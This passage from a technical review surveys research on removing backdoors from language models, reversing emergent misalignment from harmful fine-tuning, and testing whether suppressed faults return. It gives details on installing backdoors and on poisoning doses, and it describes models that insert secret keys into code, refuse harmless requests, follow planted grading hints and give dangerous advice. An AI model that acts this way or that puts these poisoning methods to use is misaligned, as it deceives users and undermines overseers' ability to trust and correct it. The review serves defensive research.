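These tests are small, and Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely trains only a small set of weights, which may have made the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo easier to remove. The method can also remove useful behavior. For example, a model that learns to answer German questions in English no longer gives German speakers answers in their own language. This matters less for harmful requests, because the developer wants the model to refuse them with or without the trigger.

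### Counterexamples with the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can write more precise counterexamples. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested such counterexamples on models with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Depending on the trigger, the model continued a text in French or German, in capitals or lowercase, in a cheerful or a gloomy tone, or with the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

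Installing the backdoors in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models used 50 gradient steps on web text, in batches of 1,024 passages, with 1% of passages carrying each backdoor. Removing a backdoor used 20 steps on new web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the passages. The original text still followed the trigger, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. If each example filled one passage, installing each backdoor took about 512 poisoned examples and removing it took about 205 counterexamples.

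A control run of 20 steps on more than 20,000 passages of web text without triggers left the attack success rates unchanged. The successful removals differed from the control only in that one passage in a hundred contained the trigger. This comparison is stronger evidence that content matters than the comparisons between Souly and colleagues' experiments, because those experiments also differed in model, learning rate and stage of training.

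Knowing the trigger does not help if the counterexamples miss the situations in which the backdoor operates. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) installed six backdoors in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with about 4 billion weights. Two made the model reply "You are stupid!", two made it decline harmless requests with a stock sentence, and two made it insert a secret key into computer code. As one of several removal methods, they added the trigger to 100 everyday instructions, paired these with normal answers, and trained the models on the pairs five times.

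The average attack success rate fell from about 99% to 29% in Gemma and 30% in Qwen, but the results differed sharply by behavior. The insults and stock refusals almost disappeared, with rates of 1% or less, while the code backdoors still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time. This is likely because the data used to install the code backdoors had already taught the model to answer normally when the trigger appeared in a request that did not involve code. Everyday instructions with the trigger therefore mostly demonstrated what the model already did, which left very little for training to correct.

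| Installed behavior | Poisoned examples | Counterexamples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to German (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 90 or 180 | 100, without the trigger | Attack success below 30% |
| French, capitals and others (Llama 3, Qwen3) | About 512 each | About 205, with the trigger | Backdoor suppressed |
| Insult or stock refusal (Gemma 3, Qwen3) | 500 | 100, with the trigger | Attack success 0% to 1% |
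| Secret key in code (Gemma 3, Qwen3) | 800 | 100, with the trigger but not chosen for code | Attack success 84% to 91.5% |

None of these studies searched for both the fewest examples needed to install a behavior and the fewest needed to remove it, so the table can't show that removal is easier than installation. It does suggest that a few hundred well-chosen examples can be enough for either when the behavior is narrow and the developer knows what to write.

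### Editing the weights

Someone who knows the trigger can also remove a backdoor without any training. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, uses activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. They run the model on the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and average the activations in each group. The difference between the averages, after a small adjustment, gives a direction $b$ of length 1 along which the trigger shifts the activations.

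Each layer adds to the activations through weight matrices. If $W$ is one of these, the simplest way to stop it from writing anything along $b$ is

$$W' = W - b\,b^\top W$$

This removed most of the insult backdoor from Gemma, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that lead the model to refuse such requests, so removing it also weakened refusal.

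NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$, and edits only along the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Because $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, the edited matrix still writes nothing along $b$. Because $R^\top u = 0$, the edit does not change what the matrix writes along the refusal directions. The method edits the layers one after another and corrects small errors as they build up. In the same test, harmful responses increased by about 6 points instead of 14.

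Across the six backdoors, NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate to 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen, and performance on general tests fell by less than 1%. The stock refusals were hardest to remove from Qwen, with up to 15.5% remaining, because the installed behavior is itself a refusal and the method protects refusals. The rate was zero for the code backdoors. But Kim and colleagues estimated the directions for those backdoors from coding prompts, while the competing method's counterexamples were general instructions, so the result is weak evidence that editing weights works better than counterexamples. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors return under further training.

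### Backdoors that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a more worrying result in *Sleeper Agents*. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two kinds of backdoor behavior, and both persisted through standard post-training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering.

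These findings don't contradict the easy removals, because the two sets of experiments had different setups. Hubinger and colleagues used larger models, hidden reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would prefer. Souly and colleagues used supervised examples, with either smaller models or, probably, a small set of trainable weights, and they acknowledge that the earlier setup may be more realistic. They also report that Hubinger and colleagues found supervised training the most effective defense, especially in smaller models, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' results.

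How closely the training targets the installed behavior probably matters too. Reinforcement learning acts on answers the model produces during training. If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, a backdoored model behaves well, and there is nothing to penalize. The German counterexamples directly showed the model a response that conflicted with the installed one, so they did not depend on the model misbehaving during training. Standard safety training contains no such examples for most behaviors an attacker might choose.

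This would also explain why the gibberish backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments outlasted most of those for harmful compliance. Safety training typically includes many refusals of harmful requests, which train the model against harmful compliance even though they don't contain the trigger, but there is no reason to include examples that train it against writing gibberish after a strange phrase. Zhang and colleagues worked with models of up to 7 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues note that the large ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size, so the pattern may differ in models with more typical training.

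Training on refusals does not always weaken a backdoor, however. In the Llama experiments, the refusals mixed in with the poisoned examples did not stop the backdoor from forming, and may have helped the model link compliance to the trigger. When the model is trained on refusals later, without poisoned examples to maintain that link, it may start refusing requests with the trigger too. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies varied only the timing of the refusals.

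In Hu and colleagues' agents, backdoors survived several stages of clean training and were stronger in larger models. This suggests that Hubinger and colleagues' concern about larger models also applies to backdoors from pretraining. A developer should not expect routine safety training to remove an unknown backdoor. The backdoor is not necessarily permanent, though, because routine safety training rarely targets the behavior in question.

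### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A developer may not know the trigger or the behavior. Bouger and colleagues found that teaching a model to ignore one trigger can also stop it from responding to others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, even though the removal data never contained the French trigger. Most of these effects ran in both directions.

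The two fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception. Removing another kind of backdoor left them working almost every time, but removing one of them somewhat affected other backdoors. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a sturdier mechanism in the model than a general change of style.

To study why some removals spread, they measured how far each removal moved the activations in every component of the model on texts containing a given trigger. They then compared the effect of removing another backdoor, $b'$, with that of removing the backdoor in question, $b$:

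$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_{b}^{(\ell)} \right|$$

Here $\bar d^{(\ell)}$ is the average size of the shift in component $\ell$. The remaining attack success rate fell as this distance shrank, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, where 1 would mean that the two had exactly the same order. The backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a certain level, and then failed quickly.

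Some of this correlation may be automatic, because models that ignore a trigger are likely to process it in similar ways however they came to ignore it. Developers also can't use the measure to check whether an unknown backdoor has been removed, since computing it requires texts that contain the trigger.

The effect extends to backdoors planted during real pretraining. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, deliberately included French and German backdoors in its pretraining data. Bouger and colleagues later added other backdoors, including a lowercase one. In the 8-billion-weight model, 20 steps aimed at removing one of the language backdoors also removed the other, and removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

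The main doubt about this proposal is that nearly all the triggers were similar. A model that learns to ignore three rare words in the middle of a text may ignore other sets of three rare words without having learned anything about backdoors in general. Only one test used a different form of trigger, a row of ten owl emojis for the cheerful backdoor. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. This result is inconclusive because the researchers had chosen two behaviors that already affected each other only modestly. An attacker who knew of the method could also design a backdoor that it would miss.

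Removing the backdoors barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% before any of this training, 70.0% after the backdoors were installed, and between 69.5% and 69.8% after the various removals. The control run without triggers ended at 69.9%, so almost all of the drop came from the extra training on web text. A developer who planted and removed decoy backdoors in the same way might still see that drop.

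Other methods target irregularities that backdoors might leave in a model. Kim and colleagues tested two of these, CROW and BD-VAX, alongside ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. Ordinary fine-tuning left average attack success rates of 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. CROW uses the same 100 examples but penalizes abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. It left average rates of 5% in Gemma and 63% in Qwen, but in Gemma it also reduced general performance by 15% and increased harmful responses by about 20 percentage points. BD-VAX trains six pairs of clean and deliberately backdoored copies to find out which weights backdoors tend to alter, suppresses those weights and then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples. It left average rates of 38% in Gemma and 28% in Qwen without reducing general performance, but required twelve additional training runs.

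Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, report similar drawbacks in defenses against a subtler kind of backdoor, which makes a model express a biased opinion when a prompt contains particular words or touches on a chosen topic. In more than 1,000 evaluations, they assumed that the attacker had built the model and could use as much poisoned data as desired. They tested CROW and a method that replaces suspicious words in the output with those of a second, trusted model. Both reduced the bias without knowledge of the trigger, but they either substantially reduced general performance or required a lot of computation. Replacing words in the output also only suppresses the backdoor, which remains in the weights.

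A developer might instead find the trigger first and then use a targeted method. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this for models that start from a blank answer and fill in many words at once, instead of writing from left to right. Their method, UNMASK, hides each token of a prompt in turn and gives it a suspicion score:

$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times \frac{m}{m + c}$$

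Influence measures how much the predicted answer changes when the token is hidden. The model assigns the token probability $c$ given the rest of the prompt and $m$ given none of it. A word that fits its context has a high $c$ and therefore a low score. A word that controls the answer but is unrelated to the rest of the prompt has a high score. For example, if $m$ is 0.009 and $c$ is 0.001, the fraction $m/(m+c)$ is 0.9, and if the values are swapped, it is 0.1.

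Once UNMASK has located the trigger, the backdoored model learns to match the predictions that a frozen copy of itself makes on 512 clean prompts. In tests with two kinds of attack on four models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% and largely preserved ordinary performance. Wang and colleagues note that the researchers who devised the two attacks say fine-tuning on clean data alone leaves these backdoors intact. UNMASK can locate a trigger only when it appears in a prompt, so it cannot find one that nobody has used yet. It also depends on the model's ability to fill in a hidden word anywhere in a text, which ordinary left-to-right language models cannot do directly.

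## Reversing broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment affects a much broader range of behavior than a backdoor does. After fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data, a model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that fewer than 200 good examples had almost completely reversed it. Later experiments qualify that result but do not overturn it.

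### How insecure code produces broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with Python code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned in the original work, and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the apparent malice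 of the answers mattered more than the code.

Researchers usually measure the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, or with a longer list of 56. A second model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The misalignment rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\#\{\text{alignment} < 30 \text{ and coherence} > 50\}}{\#\{\text{coherence} > 50\}}$$

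If 900 of 1,000 answers are coherent and 180 of those score below 30 for alignment, the misalignment rate is 20%. Excluding incoherent answers keeps garbled text from being counted as misaligned.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it does not require training on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers from any one field made the model broadly misaligned, but training on the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The team scored answers to 44 questions with a stricter rubric than usual, so their misalignment rates are not directly comparable with those of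 other studies.

To find out how much bad data the effect requires, Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. The share at which misalignment appeared ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. For health advice 25% (1,500 examples) was enough, while insecure code took 75% (4,500 examples). Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a lower bound. Because every additional bad example replaced a good one, this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share. Souly and colleagues did separate the two for backdoors.

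The kind of good data in the mixture seems to matter a lot. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 bad medical answers and an equal number of ordinary chat examples, which produced a misalignment rate of 28.5%. Deleting half of the bad answers before training lowered the rate only to 26.3%, while replacing that half with correct answers to the same questions lowered it to 14.1%.

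Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers to everyday requests. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. In the OpenAI experiment, by contrast, a mixture with 25% secure code had still produced mild misalignment. But the chat examples had mostly confined the misalignment to prompts that resemble the code in the training data. When instructed to answer in the form of a Python string, the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. The chat examples may have taught the model which contexts call for misaligned answers, much as clean number lists helped tie a trait to a name in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

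### Re-alignment in 35 steps

Wang and colleagues further fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that they had misaligned with 6,000 insecure-code examples, this time on good data. After 35 gradient steps on secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the score was 0.5%.

The paper is inconsistent about how many examples the reversal took. The text gives 120, but 35 steps with four examples each make 140, and a summary table puts full suppression at 200. These figures are between 2% and about 3% of the 6,000 examples that produced the misalignment. This ratio probably exaggerates how much easier reversal is than installation, since the researchers did not look for the smallest set that would produce the misalignment or the smallest that would reverse it.

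The model re-aligned with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with good health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original domain come closer to reversing the harmful fine-tuning, while good data from other domains mainly suppress its effects on unrelated questions.

The difference in coding is weak evidence for this, because secure code directly contradicts the original training examples and health advice has no bearing on them. Better evidence comes from inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features (2.1 million in this case), and looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They tested each candidate by adding its direction $v$ to the activations $h$:

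$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The feature with the largest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. During re-alignment with health advice, its activity fell but did not return to its original level, even though the misalignment score was close to zero.

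Some of the internal change therefore remained after the visible misbehavior stopped. This is more consistent with the misbehavior being suppressed than erased, though only a test of whether it can be reactivated could show which happened.

### Response length and apparently instant re-alignment

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster reversal, and then found a problem with their own data. They fine-tuned a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 6,000 financial questions, each paired with a risky answer and a safe one. Training had three phases, in the order risky, safe, risky or the order safe, risky, safe. The model's own weights stayed frozen, and the training program changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The smaller of their two versions added just the product of two vectors to a weight matrix:

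$$W' = W + s\,b\,a^\top$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and training adjusts only $a$ and $b$. The larger version had more capacity and covered many more matrices. At regular intervals, the researchers collected 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions (400 per test) and had GPT-4o-mini judge them.

Forty safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misalignment. The model then stayed aligned when the researchers returned to the risky data, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the risky data misaligned the re-aligned model again, and the model went through repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

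It is unclear how much this weakens the OpenAI result. According to the paper's abstract, rapid re-alignment largely disappeared after the correction for length. The body mainly supports a narrower claim, that more bad data can misalign a re-aligned model again, and one figure caption still describes re-alignment in the length-matched runs. The text gives no misalignment rates for those runs, so it does not establish how many examples re-alignment took.

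The repeated cycles also don't show that the first misalignment left a trace. Risky data could misalign the original model, so we would expect them to misalign a re-aligned one too. A second misalignment that took fewer examples than the first would be evidence against erasure, but Rao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Epifano tested the role of length more directly. He trained the models with a misalignment rate of 28.5% for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The first set paired the original medical questions with answers corrected by a model that was instructed to keep them within 25% of the length of the bad ones. The second contained correct answers to other medical questions. The third contained ordinary chat with answers matched in length to the corrected ones. A judge also scored the quality of the models' answers to medical questions that were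 not in the training data.

| Further training | Misalignment rate | Medical answer quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | About 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | About 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | About 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | About 75 |

The corrected answers worked much better than chat examples of the same length, so length can't be the whole explanation. The chat examples were unrelated to the fault, yet they produced about half of the total reduction (13.6 of 26.1 points). Part of the apparent correction therefore comes from further training on almost any reasonable answers. It also made little difference whether the corrections covered the questions on which the model had learned bad advice.

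These results come from three runs per set on one model with a very small adapter. The runs also used about twelve times as many examples as the OpenAI experiment, and Epifano gives no rates for earlier points in training, so the results don't show that 140 examples would suffice when lengths match. Superficial properties other than length can matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the prompts in the bad examples can strongly affect how much misalignment they cause. A figure such as 40 examples is not a reliable general estimate, but the finding that a modest amount of good data reverses most of the measured misalignment still holds.

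### What a single misalignment rate can hide

All these results depend on the misalignment rate, which reduces a model's behavior to one number. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested how much information this loses in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Their benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and made-up facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same field as the training data.

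For each behavior they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$, as a share of the room that was left for it to rise:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.2. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behavior every time.

The usual misalignment rate on eight questions tracked the average change across behaviors fairly well (correlation 0.84) but was much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one dataset of bad mathematics also gave a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception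 by 0.31.

A re-aligned model with a rate near zero could therefore still be more deceptive or prejudiced than it was before the harmful fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues did not test re-aligned models, so their results only raise this possibility. Each of their 104 fine-tuned models also comes from a single training run, and AI judges did the scoring.

In the OpenAI experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested their model on a wider range of misbehavior while re-aligning it with secure code. Every kind declined, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and a few had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, or about 720 examples. The figure of 140 examples applies only to the 44 questions, and complete recovery would take more.

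The questions can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat examples. With 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. With the same request, GPT-4o had a rate of 0% before any of this training. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

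Some misalignment remained, in about one answer in 250. Mixing the two kinds of data in a single training set, with 20% insecure code and 80% chat, had left far more, with 22.3% of answers misaligned on the same test. Training on good data afterwards also removed most of the context-dependent misalignment, although this took up to 10,000 examples rather than 140.

### Why reversal may be easy in this case

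One possible reason is that the misalignment is recent. A short fine-tuning run had just changed the weights, and re-alignment began immediately, before any other training could build on the change. None of these studies varied the time between harmful training and correction, so this remains a guess.

There is more support for a related explanation, that the model is no longer being taught the fault once the harmful fine-tuning ends. In the OpenAI mixtures, 1,500 secure-code examples did not fully prevent misalignment when mixed with 4,500 insecure ones. About 140 secure examples were enough when they came afterwards, without insecure ones. The contrast between 22.3% and 0.41% in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments also supports this explanation. In both comparisons, the training runs also differed in other ways, such as length, so they can't isolate the effect of order.

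The model also returns to behavior it already had. GPT-4o gave harmless answers before it was trained on insecure code, so the good examples don't have to teach it how. This would explain why correct health advice can re-align a model that became misaligned through training on code, and why ordinary chat achieves half of the reduction in Epifano's experiments. Epifano also mentions studies in which other teams reversed emergent misalignment with optimistic questions and answers about AI, or with multiple-choice exam questions. Such data contain almost no information about how to answer the evaluation questions well, so they presumably make the model resume behavior it had learned earlier. Rao and colleagues saw smaller gradient steps during safe training than during risky training, as one would expect if the safe answers were closer to what the model already tended to produce, though the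 safe and risky answers also differed in length.

Experiments that re-align models without further training give stronger support. OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful fine-tuning weakens some features and strengthens others, and that reactivating certain weakened features can re-align the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes the same approach in open models. In a Llama model misaligned by bad medical advice, strengthening a single feature connected with statements about the assistant's role lowered the misalignment rate from 22.92% to 1.67%. If strengthening one existing feature restores most of the good behavior, the fine-tuning can't have destroyed what produces it.

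Safety training is probably not the only source of a model's harmless behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets broad misalignment as an erosion of earlier safety alignment. But Wang and colleagues found similar levels of misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and its answers were mostly harmless before it was fine-tuned on bad data.

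But the harmful response may also have been available before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues identified their features using GPT-4o's pretraining data, where the toxic persona feature was already active on unpleasant characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model also made the bad training answers easier to predict, so gradient descent could lower the training loss by using it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the fine-tuning draws on an existing persona, and reports that three different edits to the weights failed to remove the disposition.

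On this view, both the harmful fine-tuning and the re-alignment mostly change which of two existing ways of answering the model uses. Re-alignment would then need only a few examples, but it would leave the harmful way of answering in place. A disposition the model learned from ordinary data, such as flattery, may be harder to reverse, since the model may never have had a settled habit of frank answers that a few examples could restore.

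## Whether a suppressed behavior returns after more training

Re-aligning a model with a few good examples seems to leave its harmful way of answering in place. He et al. ran two tests of whether suppressed behaviors return. In one, they trained the repaired model on the bad examples that had caused the fault, as an attacker could. In the other, they trained it on 6,000 worked solutions to math and coding problems, as an ordinary customer might.

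Training on bad examples can teach the behavior to any model. Its return in the attacker's test therefore shows incomplete erasure only if the model needed less training to produce it than a control model that never had the behavior.

### What the counterexamples can target

He and colleagues built the cheating model with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hints included fake grading code, answer-key metadata, claims about an expert's opinion and notes that looked like system messages. For each cheating example, the researchers took sound reasoning, inserted a few sentences about noticing the hint and deciding to follow it, and changed the final answer to the one the hint pointed to.

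The 1,000 counterexamples contain the same kinds of hint, so they contradict the cheating on exactly the kind of input where it occurs.

The model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code has no such cue, so a developer can only guess which questions to include. The researchers used 500 general questions, on subjects like reporting tax fraud or getting medical advice, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. This set suppressed the fault better than samples of the same size from two public safety datasets.

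### How the four methods work

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the good answers token by token. Combining gradient ascent on 500 of the cheating examples with ordinary training on questions without hints makes the cheating text less likely, but it gives the model no example of what to write instead when a hint appears.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training compares them. For the cheating model, the right option earned a reward of 1 and the planted option a reward of −1. Each answer then receives a score

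$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If three of four answers earn 1 and the other earns −1, the good answers score 0.58 each and the bad one −1.73. If all four earn the same reward, the group provides nothing to learn from, which happens often when a model nearly always cheats or nearly never does.

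Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), the researchers' own method, adds starting points where the answer has already gone wrong. Before training, the researchers have the faulty model write 50 answers to each question and keep the bad ones. During training, they cut these off at random points, and the repaired model continues from two of the resulting fragments and also writes answers from the beginning. The reward and the changes to the weights depend only on the text the repaired model writes. PEARL compares continuations only with others from the same starting point, so the easy cases, where the model starts from the beginning, don't outweigh the difficult ones.

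PEARL rewards a model for returning to a safe answer after it has started an unsafe one. The idea comes from earlier research by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. If those words are unsafe, the model may continue as if it had never had safety training.

### The return of cheating

The exploit rate, measured here for GPT-OSS-20B, is the share of otherwise correct answers that a hint changes to the planted answer.

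| Method | Right after suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The cheating model started at 70.3% and the original model at 26.1%. All three methods in the table brought the rate below 26.1%, making the model less susceptible to hints than it was before the fault was planted. Gradient ascent only reduced the rate to 44.7%.

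In the smaller Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent reduced the exploit rate to 0.6%, but only because the model stopped giving useful answers to questions with hints, of which it answered 0.7% correctly. GRPO left the exploit rate at 74.8%, probably because the model cheated so consistently that few groups of answers included both cheating and non-cheating ones. A short round of supervised training before GRPO fixed this, though the model lost accuracy.

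Cheating seems to return quickly, after 2,000 cheating examples. At 128 examples per batch, those amount to about 16 gradient steps, while the researchers used about 188 to create the fault. But the original model may also have learned most of its cheating in the first 16 steps. He and colleagues report no exploit rates for an untouched model trained on the same examples, so the experiment can't show whether the suppressed model learns to cheat faster than an untouched one. After PEARL, the exploit rate was still below that of the original model.

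Training on the reasoning problems avoids part of this difficulty, since the problems don't teach cheating. The exploit rate in GPT-OSS-20B still roughly doubled for each of the three methods. This shows that suppression can fade under unrelated training, but it doesn't show that the planted fault was returning. The rates stayed below the original model's, so the repaired models may only have been losing some of their extra resistance to cheating.

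Training on the same reasoning data lowered the exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% in the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to repair. The models repaired with supervised fine-tuning and PEARL ended at 4.5% and 4.0%. Ordinary training thus removed most of a planted fault that a targeted method had left in place, and the choice of repair method made little difference to the final rate.

PEARL was not always the most durable method. In Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had cheating rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less. He et al. attribute this to supervised fine-tuning's counterexamples, which directly target the hint. This can't fully explain the difference, because PEARL used the same 1,000 questions, and supervised fine-tuning was less durable than PEARL in GPT-OSS-20B despite using the same targeted data.

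### The return of broad misalignment

For the model trained on insecure code, the results appear to include the necessary control. A table shows misalignment rates on the eight standard questions as the researchers trained each model on more insecure code, up to 18,000 examples (three passes through the original 6,000). The "Base" row starts with a misalignment rate of 1.45% and an alignment score of 83, which matches GPT-OSS-20B's score before any training on insecure code.

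| Model | No further insecure code | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model (control) | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Supervised training on 500 safety answers | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Supervised training on 6,000 secure-code examples | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| GRPO after a supervised warm-up | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL after a supervised warm-up | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

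The misaligned model had a misalignment rate of 29.5% before suppression. He et al. call supervised suppression fragile because further training brought the rate back up to nearly 15%. But a model that had never been misaligned reached almost 27% when trained on the same data. Even plain supervised fine-tuning therefore passes this test by the standard of erasure, because the suppressed model ended with a lower rate than the model that had never been misaligned.

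The repaired models had trained on safety data that the control had not seen, which could have added enough resistance to hide a remaining trace of the fault. A better control would be an untouched model trained on the same 500 safety answers before the insecure code. The comparison also depends somewhat on the judge when there are few training examples. After 500 examples, one of three alternative judges rated the supervised model more misaligned than the control (13.9% against 5.6%), while the other two rated it less misaligned. After 18,000 examples, all three rated the control more misaligned.

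Part of PEARL's large advantage in the table comes from how the comparison was set up. PEARL generates three times as many answers per question as GRPO with groups of the same size, and the supervised warm-up seems to have made GRPO's effect less durable. Without the warm-up and with equal numbers of answers, misalignment reached 1.50% after 18,000 examples with GRPO and 0.12% with PEARL. GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards for the two methods and judged the results, so PEARL could have trained the model to score well with that particular judge. But the alternative judges also found very little misalignment after PEARL.

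Training on the reasoning problems didn't bring the misalignment back. In the supervised model, its rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. The broad fault therefore stayed suppressed under unrelated training better than the narrow one did, even though its counterexamples had been less targeted. This may be because the original model almost never gave misaligned answers but already followed hints quite often.

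### Drifting back toward the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that later training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one. Since pretraining uses far more data than alignment, they expect further training to move an aligned model back toward its pretraining behavior, including behavior that alignment suppressed. They call this tendency elasticity.

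Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10, so a model that predicts a dataset well can store it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of new data, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two. The theorem states that

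$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

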